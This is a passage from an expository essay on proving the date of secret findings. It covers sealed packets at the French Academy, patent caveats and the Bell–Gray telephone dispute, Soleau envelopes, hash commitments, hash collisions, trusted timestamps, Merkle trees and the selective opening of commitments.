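A sealed packet can contain a correct idea but omit the hardest part of carrying it out. In February 1901, Charles Bertolus of Saint-Étienne deposited a proposal to replace the carbon filament in electric lamps with a metal that could withstand higher temperatures, such as tungsten. He was right that a hotter filament would give more light for the same energy, and his deposit came before the Hungarian company Tungsram filed its first patent on a tungsten lamp in 1903. But the main problem was how to make thin wire from tungsten, which is brittle, and Bertolus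 did not mention it. When the commission opened the packet in 2010, it found a good idea with an early date, but no evidence that he could have built the lamp.

Some authors seem to hope that the Academy's name will lend their claims credibility. According to Carosella and Buser, over roughly the past fifty years the Academy has received bulky packets from authors who ignore or reject established science. These authors usually ask for them to be opened after a few years, hoping for recognition without going through a journal, but they have never received it.

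### Trust in the custodian

A sealed deposit is reliable only if the Academy is honest and careful. A dishonest official could open an envelope and pass on the contents, write a false date in the register, or replace the document. Carosella and Buser mention no case of this, but their commission belongs to the Academy, so they are not neutral.

The receipt records the packet's original date and number, which gives the author some protection if an official denies that the packet arrived or changes its date. But nothing on the receipt depends on the document's contents, so it would still match the packet if someone swapped the pages. It also doesn't protect outsiders if the author and the custodian cheat together, because they can write whatever receipt they need. This was a plausible concern because the Academy's own members deposited packets, and a rival who lost a dispute to a member had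 to trust that member's colleagues about the date.

Even an honest custodian can lose a document. France's society of engineers, IESF (2021), runs a similar service and requires two copies of each document so that it can store them separately. Its rules also disclaim all responsibility for the loss or destruction of a packet. If a packet is destroyed, its author still has a receipt, but nobody can read the document it was issued for. Anagrams reduced this risk because several correspondents held copies and could check them against each other.

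Even if the custodian behaves perfectly, the right of withdrawal lets an author who realises that a packet is wrong take it back unread. Blondlot could have asked for his four packets back the day after Wood's visit. Under the 2004 rules, the register would still show when a withdrawn packet arrived and left, but titles are optional, so it might not show what the packet was about. Someone trying to work out how often a depositor had been right could count the withdrawn packets but might not know what they had claimed.

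This way out is no longer available once the author dies, because heirs can only ask for an opening. An embarrassing packet still in the archive will stay there until the Academy opens it, usually long after anyone's reputation depends on it. The limit of two deposits a year also makes it harder for one person to seal many incompatible predictions and later open only the one that turned out to be right, though an author could still do so by spreading the deposits over several years or asking friends to make some of them.

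## Patent caveats, Soleau envelopes and dated deposits in law

A scientist who proves that she had an idea first wins credit for it, though two people can share credit, as Newton and Leibniz do for the calculus. A patent is harder to share because its owner can stop other people from using the invention for a number of years, even if they thought of it independently. In exchange, the inventor must publish how the invention works. The U.S. *Patent Act of 1836* required a description clear enough for a skilled person to build it.

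The law therefore gives little to an inventor who dates an invention and keeps it secret. The date may help in a contest over who invented first, or let the inventor go on using the invention after someone else has patented it, but it does not let the inventor stop others from using it. Under the rules of the Académie des sciences, a sealed packet carries none of a patent's legal rights.

### The American caveat

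From 1836 to 1910, an inventor in the United States who needed more time to finish an invention could file a caveat, a notice that set out its purpose and main features. Under the 1836 act, a caveat cost $20, which counted towards the fee for a later patent. The Patent Office kept the caveat in its secret archives. If someone else applied for an overlapping patent within a year, the office had to write to the first inventor, who had three months to file a full application. If the two claims conflicted, the office decided who had priority.

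The Academy offers no such warning, but patent officials could give one only by reading the caveats and comparing them with new applications. An inventor therefore had to trust them to be discreet and to remember. In *Phelps et al. v. Brown et al.* (Circuit Court, D. Connecticut, 1859), two inventors had filed caveats for the same invention three months apart. The first applied for a patent seven months after the second caveat, well within the year, but the commissioner never told the second inventor about the application. The office granted patents to both inventors, the second fifteen months after the first.

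Thomas Edison tried to use caveats as a general record of his work. According to the Edison Papers project, in 1889 and 1890 he put unrelated subjects such as phonographs and electric railways into the same caveat. The Patent Office objected, and he went back to one subject at a time. The project has found only two caveats that he filed after 1891.

### Bell and Gray on 14 February 1876

The most famous caveat is the one Elisha Gray, an electrical engineer from Illinois, filed on 14 February 1876 for sending the human voice by telegraph. In his design, the voice moved a wire in a liquid, which changed the electrical resistance and made the current vary with the sound. On the same day, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, filed a full patent application that also covered transmitting speech and briefly mentioned varying the resistance.

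The examiner, Zenas Wilber, noticed the overlap and suspended Bell's application for three months so that Gray could complete a full application. Bell's lawyers objected that a caveat protected its author only against later applications, and asked the office to check which document had come first. Bell's fee was the fifth entry of the day in the office's cash book, and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. The acting commissioner accepted this evidence, Wilber lifted the suspension, and Bell received his patent on 7 March. Three days later, he sent his first intelligible sentence by telephone, using a liquid transmitter similar to Gray's.

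A cash book shows when a clerk recorded a payment, which may not be when the document arrived. Gray's supporters have argued that his caveat reached the office first and waited in a basket while Bell's lawyer insisted on an immediate entry for Bell's application. French officials were already recording the day and hour of each patent application, as a law of 1844 required.

American law then favoured the first inventor over the first applicant, so the hour of filing should not have decided who owned the telephone. But Gray took his lawyer's advice and did not file a full application that spring. When he later contested the matter, an examiner found that his caveat showed he had been the first to conceive of and disclose the variable-resistance method, but that he had lost his right to it by not completing the invention until others had demonstrated its usefulness.

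The archive's secrecy also came into question in 1886, when Wilber swore that he had shown Gray's caveat to Bell and taken $100 from him. He had sworn to a different account only months earlier, and Bell denied the story under oath, so the affidavit is poor evidence. Still, an inventor can't easily prove that nobody looked at a secret held in an office where a rival has business.

The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888 by four votes to three. It acknowledged that he had not yet transmitted intelligible speech when he applied, but ruled that this did not matter if his description would enable a skilled person to do it.

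### What the French law of 1844 left to the secret inventor

Carosella and Buser, in Pour la Science, quote the French patent law of 1844 as stating that a sealed memoir at a learned society, opened after a patent application, does not establish priority. The full text of the law, which the Bureau international de la propriété industrielle printed in 1885, contains no such sentence, but article 31 leads to the same result. Under that article, an invention stopped being new only if it had received enough publicity before the application for other people to carry it out, and a sealed memoir that nobody had read gave it no publicity.

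Suppose Anne sealed a description of a new loom in 1850, and Paul, who had never heard of her, patented the same loom in 1852. Anne's packet could not cancel his patent. The 1844 law had no provision on whether Paul could stop her from using her own loom, but the criminal chamber of France's highest court had held on 30 March 1849 that a person already using a process had a complete defence against someone who patented it later.

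The French parliament wrote the right of prior personal possession into law in 1968, and French Business Law's *Article L613-7* gives the current wording. The right protects anyone who, in good faith, possessed the invention on French territory when someone else applied for the patent. They may go on exploiting the invention despite the patent, but can transfer the right only together with the business it belongs to.

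The Centre du droit de l'entreprise's legal study *Dossiers Brevets 1978 II* (1978) explains how far the right extends. The holder owes the patent owner no royalties and can use the invention in any quantity. The holder doesn't have to be an inventor, so a company that learned the secret through a contract can qualify, but someone who stole it cannot. Several people can hold the right at once, and none of them can use it to stop the patent owner or each other from using the invention.

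French lawyers have argued for more than a century about what it means to possess an invention. Eugène Pouillet thought a clear description or a set of drawings was enough, since a person who had worked out every detail of a machine plainly possessed it. Paul Roubier replied that the right existed to protect people who had spent money on production. He saw no reason for the law to rescue someone who had only written the idea down and had neglected to apply promptly for a patent. Parliament left the question unsettled in the 1968 law. Drafts referred first to a person who "used" the invention and later to one who "had knowledge" of it, but the Senate replaced this with the vaguer "was in possession".

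Courts have mostly taken a position between the two. In 1966, the Paris court of appeal required a person to be able to start production without delay, even if production had not begun. In 1973, France's highest court protected a company that had taken over a builder's method for prefabricated houses, with the moulds and equipment, but had not built any houses itself before someone else applied for a patent. Relying on documents alone is riskier. Kluwer IP Law's *Valorom v. Urba Waste Vauche* (2015) reports that a Paris court rejected a claim in 2014 because plans for carrying out the invention were insufficient evidence of possession. The question is still open, according to SFORL's *Contrefaçon et possession personnelle antérieure* (2024), a guide from the French society of ear, nose and throat doctors. Claimants must generally show at least intellectual knowledge of the invention, and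 courts sometimes also require them to have put it into practice.

### The Soleau envelope

The usual way to prepare evidence for such a case is a Soleau envelope, named after its inventor, Eugène Soleau. A ministerial order of 13 March 1914 set up the procedure. The paper envelope had two compartments, and the depositor put the same description in each. The French patent office, now called INPI, dated both, returned one and kept the other. If either side later altered its copy, the two would no longer match, a check that a receipt from the Academy does not provide.

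A Soleau envelope held at most seven A4 sheets, according to Sasiuk and Cayssol (2022) in *Protecting and managing intellectual property*. INPI kept its copy for five years, and the depositor could pay to extend this once, to ten years. By the late 1970s, INPI was receiving more than 7,000 envelopes a year, about half the number of patent applications from French applicants. It received 36,731 in 2016, according to INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017).

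An online version, eSoleau, opened in December 2016, and the paper envelope disappeared in April 2023, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Proving the anteriority of a non-patentable creation* (2023). INPI's *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025) describes two ways to use it. The depositor can upload up to 100 files, totalling up to two gigabytes, for INPI to store. Alternatively, the depositor's browser can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of each file and send only the hashes. INPI then never receives the documents, so its staff can't leak them, but the depositor has to keep every file unchanged. A deposit of up to 50 megabytes costs €15 for five years, and the depositor can extend it to twenty. After that, INPI deletes it.

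The date on a Soleau envelope has no special legal force. According to the 1978 study, a deposit with a learned society, documents left with a notary, or a carefully kept laboratory notebook was equally good evidence. The Academy's packets therefore kept some commercial value after 1844. Anne could not have used her packet to challenge Paul's patent, but it could have helped her defend her right to use the loom.

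### The United States changes its rule

Proof of when a secret invention was conceived used to matter more in the United States than in France. Suppose Anne conceives of an invention in January and applies for a patent in December, while Paul conceives of it in March and applies in June. France would give the patent to Paul because he applied first, but the United States would have given it to Anne if she could prove the January date and show that she had worked diligently to complete the invention. Companies therefore had employees sign and date their notebooks in front of witnesses.

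The America Invents Act ended this for applications filed from 16 March 2013. The patent now normally goes to the first inventor to file, here Paul. Anne's notebook still helps if she accuses him of copying her, but she must also show that he got the idea from her. American law also has a defence for prior users, but it generally requires at least a year of commercial use in the United States before the patent application, so a sealed description of something Anne never used commercially would not qualify.

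The closest thing to a caveat today is a provisional patent application, which Congress introduced in 1995. The Patent Office records the filing date but doesn't examine or publish the application. If the inventor files a full application within a year, she can keep the earlier date for whatever the provisional application properly described. She can therefore keep the invention secret for a year, but must then usually choose between publishing it and giving up the date.

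### Applications that the state keeps sealed

The US government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The application keeps its filing date and the inventor can ask for compensation, but disclosing the invention can lead to prison.

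Secrecy orders have often covered cryptography. William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1933, and the patent office granted it in 2000, long after his death. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had designed. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within two months.

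In France, the applicant can flag an invention as sensitive. INPI assigns a number online, but the online request omits even the title. The applicant sends the description on paper, in an inner envelope, along with two copies of a notice for the defence authorities. INPI returns one copy as a receipt.

A secrecy order is some evidence that publishing a result would be dangerous, since officials have read the application and decided that it would be. But outsiders cannot examine their reasons, and the quick reversal in Davida's case suggests that the first decision can be hasty.

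### Electronic dates in court

Some electronic dates now carry more weight in European law than a Soleau envelope does. A qualified time stamp is presumed accurate, as described earlier, so an opponent has to disprove the date. Someone who relies on an ordinary electronic time stamp has to persuade the judge that it is reliable, although the court cannot reject it merely because it is electronic or unqualified. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are in the correct order and have not been altered.

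On 20 March 2025, a French court cited time stamps on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, in ruling for the fashion company AZ Factory. The company had sued a clothing wholesaler, Valeria Moda, in Marseille over silk pyjamas decorated with sketches by the late designer Alber Elbaz. AZ Factory's lawyer told The Fashion Law, for its article *AZ Factory Nabs Landmark Win in Blockchain-Backed Copyright Case*, that the ruling was the first of its kind in France and possibly in Europe.

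A time stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. It cannot show who drew a sketch, so the title of Goodwin's *France Takes Pioneering Step in Recognizing Blockchain Time-Stamping as Proof of Authorship* (2025) goes too far. DDG, the law firm that won the case, more cautiously says the ruling recognized proof of the creation date, though strictly a stamp doesn't prove that either. The court does not seem to have relied on the stamps alone. According to Anchorify's *Marseille Court Ruling* (2025), the judges weighed them freely alongside a bailiff's report and other material before awarding €11,900. Anchorify sells blockchain time stamps, so it had little reason to play down their importance.

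### Dates without a verdict on the contents

INPI will date a mistaken theory or a recipe for a poison as readily as a useful invention, and it cannot tell them apart if it receives only hashes. Even a patent does not necessarily settle whether an invention works or is safe. Under the 1844 law, the French government granted patents without examining them and did not guarantee that the invention was real or had merit. Patent holders who advertised a patent without adding the words "without government guarantee" could be fined up to 1,000 francs. A court could cancel a patent on an invention that endangered public safety, but by then anyone could have asked to read the description at the ministry.

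## Hash commitments and trusted timestamps

An author who deposits only a hash, as eSoleau allows, does not have to trust a custodian to keep the document secret. A cryptographic hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. It turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Even a tiny change to a file gives a completely different hash, so comparing two hashes does not show whether the files are similar.

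A hash function needs two properties to work as a commitment. It must resist inversion, meaning that nobody who has only a hash can feasibly find a file that produces it. It must also resist collisions, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Collisions exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that someone can prove SHA-256 has collisions without knowing one. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years on a computer that made a trillion attempts a second.

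### From document to commitment

Suppose that Maria has discovered an attack and wants to keep it secret until engineers have repaired the systems it affects. She can commit to her write-up with the formula

*c* = *H*(document, salt),

where *H* is the hash function and the salt is random data that plays the part of *r* in the earlier formula for commitments. Maria generates a salt of 32 random bytes, joins it to the document, calculates *c* and publishes it. When the repair is ready, she opens the commitment by publishing the document and the salt, so that anyone can check them against *c*.

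She has to keep the exact file, because the check will fail if her word processor changes one invisible character when she saves it again. She should also state the salt's length in advance. Otherwise, she could later drop an embarrassing last sentence from the document by claiming it was part of the salt.

Without the salt, other people could test guesses against the hash, as Tom could with the football clubs. They would need at most two guesses to identify a "yes" or "no". A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so a computer that tried ten million a second would find it within 100 seconds. *Our Technology*, a page from the timestamp seller Surety, states that nobody can learn anything about a file from its fingerprint. That claim is too strong for guessable content. A long technical paper is hard to guess, but a one-line statement that Maria has broken a certain encryption standard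 is not, because only a few dozen standards are in wide use. With a 32-byte salt, a guesser would also have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> salts for each standard.

A hash commitment is much more flexible than an anagram. The document can be as long as a book, and *c* reveals neither its length nor its letters. Binding depends on the hash function rather than on how cleverly someone can rearrange a sentence.

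### Twelve winners of one election

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) claimed to have predicted the winner using a Sony PlayStation 3. They published only a hash of their prediction, supposedly to avoid influencing voters. On the same page, they revealed that they had prepared twelve PDF documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They released ten of them, including those for John McCain, Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. If they had kept quiet, they could have opened the commitment with the Obama file after the election and discarded the rest.

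They used MD5, a hash function that was still common although the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had found collisions in it in 2004. Wang's colliding files were random-looking strings, and two documents that hid them had to be otherwise identical. Many practitioners therefore thought the attack would do little harm.

Stevens and colleagues used a more powerful method, called a chosen-prefix collision, which works on any two documents. MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. The method calculates random-looking blocks to add to each document so that the two internal states become equal. If the files are identical from there on, the states stay equal and the final hashes match. Giving twelve documents the same hash took eleven collisions, because each collision reduced the number of different states by one. Each took less than two days on one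 PlayStation and an ordinary PC. The researchers put the extra blocks in a hidden image in each PDF. Each file named only one candidate, so someone who received just one file could not have told that eleven others existed.

In *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Simpson (2007) called this a parlour trick that showed a weakness in PDF, not in MD5. De Weger replied that any format with room for a few random blocks would have worked. Simpson had a point, because collisions are much harder to hide in plain English text. But a commitment also includes a salt, which is supposed to look random. If Maria could choose a salt of any length, she could hide the colliding blocks there and keep the document in plain English. This is another reason to fix a short salt length in advance. The method also worked outside PDFs. In *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5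 and applications*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2012) describe how a commercial authority signed an ordinary website certificate for them, and its signature was equally valid on a second certificate that let them act as an authority themselves.

A cheater has to prepare every version before publishing the hash. If Maria had hashed only one document with MD5 in 2007, she would still have no practical way to find a different one with the same hash. But outsiders can't tell whether she prepared one document or several, so her hash is no longer good evidence.

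In 2007, Marc Stevens and colleagues predicted that SHA-1, a stronger function, would probably fail eventually too. In 2017, Stevens and researchers at Google published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash, after about 2<sup>63</sup> hash calculations. Researchers published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020. Nobody has published a collision in SHA-256 or in SHA-3, a newer family of functions that Anthropic uses for its ledger.

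### An authority that signs the time

A hash does not contain a date. Maria would get the same 64 characters whether she computed it today or in ten years. She therefore needs a trusted timestamp, which is evidence from someone else that the hash existed by a given time.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that records when it receives a document and keeps a copy. This is a digital version of the French Academy's method and has similar weaknesses. If the client sends only a hash, the document stays secret. The service can then add the time and attach a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. The client keeps the signed result, so it doesn't matter if the service later loses its records.

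*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, turned this design into an internet standard. A timestamp authority receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and should refuse hash functions it knows to be weak. Anyone who sees two tokens with the same hash can infer that they probably refer to the same file. Authors can prevent this by each adding a different salt, so that identical documents have different hashes.

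A January 2025 draft from ETSI, a European standards body, required timestamping authorities to be accurate to within one second. Two tokens with that accuracy reliably show which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart.

The weakness is that everyone must trust the authority to be honest and to keep its key secret. A dishonest authority, or anyone who steals the key, can sign any date. Adams and colleagues warn that after a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even a genuine one, unless other records help to distinguish genuine tokens from forgeries. They suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

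This weakness matters more when the sealed document is about cryptography. If Maria has secretly broken the signature scheme that an authority uses, she can forge its tokens and give her discovery any date she wants.

### Linking each stamp to the next

Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to stop even a dishonest service from issuing false dates. They noticed that nobody knows in advance who will ask for a stamp or which hashes they will send. In their scheme, each certificate therefore includes information from the one before. The certificate for request number *n* is

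*C*<sub>*n*</sub> = (*n*, *t*<sub>*n*</sub>, *id*<sub>*n*</sub>, *y*<sub>*n*</sub>; *L*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *t* is the time, *id* identifies the client and *y* is the client's hash. The link *L*<sub>*n*</sub> contains the time, client and hash from request *n* − 1, along with a hash of that request's own link. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

Suppose Maria's certificate is number 500 and Tom doubts its date. He can ask client 501 for the next certificate, which should contain Maria's hash. If he suspects that client 501 is colluding, he can check with client 502, and so on in either direction. The service cannot insert a new document into last month's sequence because other clients already hold the certificates on either side, and it cannot date a document to next month because it does not yet have the requests that will come just before. Its only way to cheat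 is to invent a chain of fake clients longer than Tom is willing to check.

Tom has to trust that at least some clients are independent of the service and have kept their certificates. The chain shows only that Maria's request came after the previous request and before the next one, so the date is less precise when the service receives few requests. The order of the chain does not depend on signatures, so Maria could not move her hash earlier by breaking a signature scheme.

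Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. A fixed calculation on Maria's hash determines which other members must sign it with the current time. To get a false date, she needs a hash that selects only members willing to lie. If one member in ten is dishonest and the scheme requires twenty signatures, she would have to try about 10<sup>20</sup> hashes.

### A tree of hashes and a small advertisement

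Following a long chain takes work. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced it by arranging the hashes in a tree. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree after Ralph Merkle, who had used one for a different purpose. Here is a tree for four people who want to stamp documents on the same day:

```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
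                 /                \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /       \            /       \
        h1       h2          h3       h4
        |        |           |        |
       Ben     Chloe       Maria    David
```

The bottom row, or leaves, holds each person's commitment. The service hashes them in pairs, repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains, and publishes only the root. To prove later that her commitment *h3* was in the tree, Maria needs two other hashes, *h4* and *h12*, and a note of which side each goes on. Tom calculates *H*(*h3*, *h4*) to get *h34*, then *H*(*h12*, *h34*), and checks that the result matches the published root. To substitute another document and still reach the same root, Maria would need to find a collision.

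The proof grows very slowly as the tree gains leaves. A tree with a million leaves needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Maria does not have to see the other documents or show hers to anyone. But David's proof includes *h3*, so he could test guesses about her document if she had left out the salt.

The root can be published anywhere that many people will see it and keep copies. Haber and Stornetta founded Surety, which since 1995 has published a hash in a small classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*. Haber recalls in the interview *Genesis of Blockchain* that the first such advertisement ran in 1991, when the code was still at Bellcore. Each week's hash depends on every request the company has received since the commercial service began. To backdate a stamp, a forger would have to change copies of an old newspaper in libraries around the world. Surety explains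 that a customer with the seal and the newspaper can check them without the company's help.

The newspaper alone dates a document only to within a week, so people must trust Surety's clock for a more precise time. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) adds that users must trust Surety not to refuse requests, and trust the newspaper to last and to print the same value for every reader.

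### Transparency logs and Bitcoin

A transparency log is a public ledger that uses a Merkle tree to show that nobody has removed or altered its entries. The best-known ones are part of a system called Certificate Transparency and record the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The operator regularly signs and publishes a root that covers every entry so far. Anyone who saved an old root can use a short list of hashes to check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one.

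An operator could still cheat by showing different trees to different people. Users therefore have to trust that outsiders save the roots and compare them. How precisely an entry can be dated depends on how often outsiders save the roots. If somebody saved the roots on Monday and Tuesday, and Maria's entry is only in Tuesday's tree, it must have entered the log between those two saves, whatever time the operator wrote beside it.

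Bitcoin spreads the trust more widely. Miners, who compete to add blocks of transactions to its blockchain, do the jobs of both Surety and the newspaper. The free software project OpenTimestamps runs servers that put users' hashes into the blockchain without charge or registration. The user's browser calculates the hash, so the document never leaves the user's computer.

Each Bitcoin block carries a time, but this time is imprecise. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (2016), Peter Todd, who develops OpenTimestamps, explains that a dishonest miner can backdate a block and an honest miner's clock can be wrong. He proposes taking the latest time in a run of several blocks and adding two hours. He calculated that if half the mining power were dishonest, a run of seven blocks would include at least one honest block 99 per cent of the time. Another developer,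 Tom Harding, objected that a group with that much power could build a false chain of any length. Todd conceded that he had assumed dishonest miners would not be willing to lose money on blocks that the network would reject. He added that people with up-to-date Bitcoin software would not be fooled by such blocks.

Todd suggests rounding the date up to the next day for ordinary users, which is accurate enough for most claims about when someone made a discovery. Users do not have to trust any company, but they must trust that dishonest miners do not control most of the computing power and that their own copy of the blockchain is the real one.

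### Whose hash is it?

Anyone can copy a published hash. Suppose that Maria posts hers on her website on Monday morning but does not get a timestamp until Tuesday. Paul copies the hash and gets a timestamp on Monday afternoon. He can't open the commitment at first, but when Maria opens it a year later by publishing the document and the salt, he can open it too, and his timestamp is earlier than hers. The timestamping authority cannot settle the dispute, because tokens under RFC 3161 must not identify the person who requested them.

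Maria can prevent this by writing her name in the document before she hashes it. Paul's timestamp would then be evidence for a paper by Maria. Attaching a digital signature to the finished hash is weaker, since Paul can remove it and attach his own. But anyone can type a name, so an enemy could timestamp a foolish prediction under Maria's name and reveal it after it failed. The best method is to sign the named document first and then hash the document and signature together. Bayer and colleagues point out that a timestamp also keeps the signature useful if someone later steals Maria's key, because it shows that the signature was made before the theft, when only she could have made it.

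A stamped hash is good evidence that a document existed by the stamped date and hasn't changed since. It is also some evidence of authorship, although a thief could put his own name and signature on Maria's draft before hashing it. Like a sealed envelope, it is no evidence that the document is correct or that the attack is severe. It also doesn't show that Maria has disclosed everything. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company could hash every document it creates, list the hashes in a daily log and timestamp the log. Outsiders could then detect that a document was missing, but only if the company had logged it.

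### Renewing a stamp before it weakens

A timestamp can become weaker evidence while the document stays sealed, because if someone breaks the hash function behind it, all the earlier stamps come into question. Haber and Stornetta contrasted this with electronic payments, which stay valid even if someone later breaks the function that protected them. They cited MD4, a predecessor of MD5, as a practical hash function that seemed reasonably secure. The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin published collisions in it five years later.

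The solution is to get a new stamp with a stronger method before the old one fails. Maria has to use the new hash function to hash the document together with its old certificate, then have the result stamped. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta thought it was enough to stamp the old certificate again, but they corrected this with Bayer a year later. The old certificate contains only the old hash, so if Maria can find two documents with that hash, a renewal that covers only the certificate fits both. Including the document ties the new certificate to one document. It also preserves the original date, because nobody could yet have forged the old certificate at the time of renewal. Maria still sends only a hash, so the document stays secret.

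If Maria used MD5 in 2003 and renewed her stamp with SHA-256 before Wang's attack in 2004, she would keep the 2003 date. If she waited until 2010, the new stamp would prove that the document existed in 2010, but a sceptic could argue she had forged the earlier evidence.

Signatures need renewal too. Adams and colleagues recommend stamping tokens again because every signing key has a limited life. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) requires providers who follow its standards to choose hash functions according to how long the stamp should last. For a secret that may stay sealed for decades, Maria could also publish two hashes of the same salted document from unrelated functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. To cheat, she would then need two documents that collide under both functions.

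If Maria leaves out the salt in 2026, renewing the evidence later will not fix the mistake. People can go on testing guesses for as long as the hash exists, with faster computers each year. She also has to keep the document, the salt and every certificate, and somebody with access to the document must renew the evidence each time. By contrast, Doeblin's notebook lay untouched for sixty years, and the Academy's register was still good evidence of its date. If Maria dies and nobody knows about her file, there may be no one who can show which document the hash came from.

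## Opening only some commitments, and Anthropic's public ledger of findings

A timestamped hash fixes one document, but it doesn't show how many other documents its author stamped on the same day. An author can make many commitments and reveal only the ones that turned out well, a trick known as selective opening. The author doesn't need to break a hash function or forge a date, because every opened document is genuine and readers are misled only by not being told about the rest.

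### A perfect forecast from 1,024 documents

Suppose Maria wants a reputation as a forecaster. In January, she picks ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so she writes a document for each, adds a salt to every document and has all the hashes timestamped. By December, exactly one document is right about all ten questions. She opens that one and deletes the other 1,023. Tom checks the document against its hash and January timestamp, and both are valid.

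Binding doesn't prevent this, because it only stops Maria from changing a document after she has sealed it. The 2008 election "prediction" required twelve documents with the same hash. Each of Maria's 1,024 documents has its own hash, so her method works even with the strongest hash function available.

If she knows nothing about the questions and seals *k* different sets of answers, the chance that one of them is perfect is *k*/1,024. Tom doesn't know *k*, so he can't tell whether a perfect forecast is impressive, as it would be if *k* were 1, or worthless, as it would be if *k* were 1,024. Even thirty questions have only about a billion possible sets of answers, and a computer that makes ten million hashes a second could cover them all in under two minutes.

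Maria can avoid publishing a suspiciously long list by putting all 1,024 hashes in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root. To open the winning forecast, she gives Tom ten other hashes from the tree. He can tell from their number that the tree had room for about a thousand documents, but he would also expect a tree that large if she had used a service that combines many people's hashes.

An anonymous Twitter account, @FifNdhs, did something similar in July 2014, when Germany beat Argentina in the football World Cup final. It claimed to prove that FIFA, football's governing body, was corrupt. Its posts from before the match correctly predicted the 1–0 score, a German win in extra time, a goal in the second half of extra time and Mario Götze as a scorer. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explains how to fake this. The owner locks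 the account so that strangers can't read it, posts every likely outcome, deletes the wrong ones and then unlocks it. Somebody took a screenshot before the owner of @FifNdhs had finished deleting, and the wrong posts included one predicting an Argentine win on penalties.

The dates on the surviving posts were genuine. As the statistician Thomas Lumley wrote in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014), Twitter can prove that someone made a prediction but not that they didn't also make a different one. He added that he would have paid attention if the account had predicted Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. Even then, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many posts the owner had deleted, since someone could cover every score from 0–0 to 9–9, including 7–1, with only a hundred posts.

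This kind of cheating works when the author can list all the possible outcomes. Maria can't seal a working attack on a cipher by writing down every conceivable attack. But she could seal a few dozen one-line claims, each saying she had broken a different cipher, and open the matching claim after somebody else publishes a real break. A commitment to a withheld finding is therefore much better evidence if the sealed document contains the whole method.

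### Hiding failures without contradicting oneself

Maria's 1,024 forecasts contradict each other, so anyone who saw two of them would know she was cheating. An author can also mislead people with commitments that are all sincere. If she seals one honest answer to each of a hundred questions, gets sixty right and opens only those sixty, she appears never to be wrong. René Blondlot could have silently withdrawn his failures in this way by asking the French Academy to return his packets on N-rays unread.

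Other authors never commit to an unwelcome finding. A company might run a test, look at the result and seal it only if it is flattering. Since no hash of the other results exists, nobody can detect the omission even from a complete list of commitments.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, avoided this in one case, when they described how Anthropic used its model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. They also reported that all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

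### Defences against selective opening

| Defence | What it does | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public count | Shows how many commitments an author has made | Hide many documents behind one Merkle root, or use several names |
| No deletion | Keeps failed commitments on the list | Leave them sealed |
| Opening everything by a deadline | Exposes wrong and contradictory documents | Don't commit to unwelcome results, or argue that opening them would be dangerous |
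| Cap on entries | Leaves too few documents to cover every outcome | Recruit friends to make more |
| Prior registration | Makes the author announce a test before knowing its result | Run the test privately first |

These defences work best together. If every deposit is counted and none can be deleted, Tom knows that Maria sealed 1,024 documents, and he can treat any that stay sealed after the deadline as failures. That is fair for forecasts but less fair for a dangerous attack, which the author may have good reason to keep secret for longer. A cap on deposits works well for individuals. Under the French Academy's limit of two a year, Maria would need 511 friends to cover ten questions. But a cap that low would be useless for a company with thousands of findings.

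Only prior registration helps much with findings that an author never seals, and medicine has the most experience with it. If a company tests twenty useless drugs and each trial has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, it can expect one drug to look effective. Doctors who saw only that trial would be misled. Sponsors are therefore supposed to enter each trial in a public register before the first patient joins.

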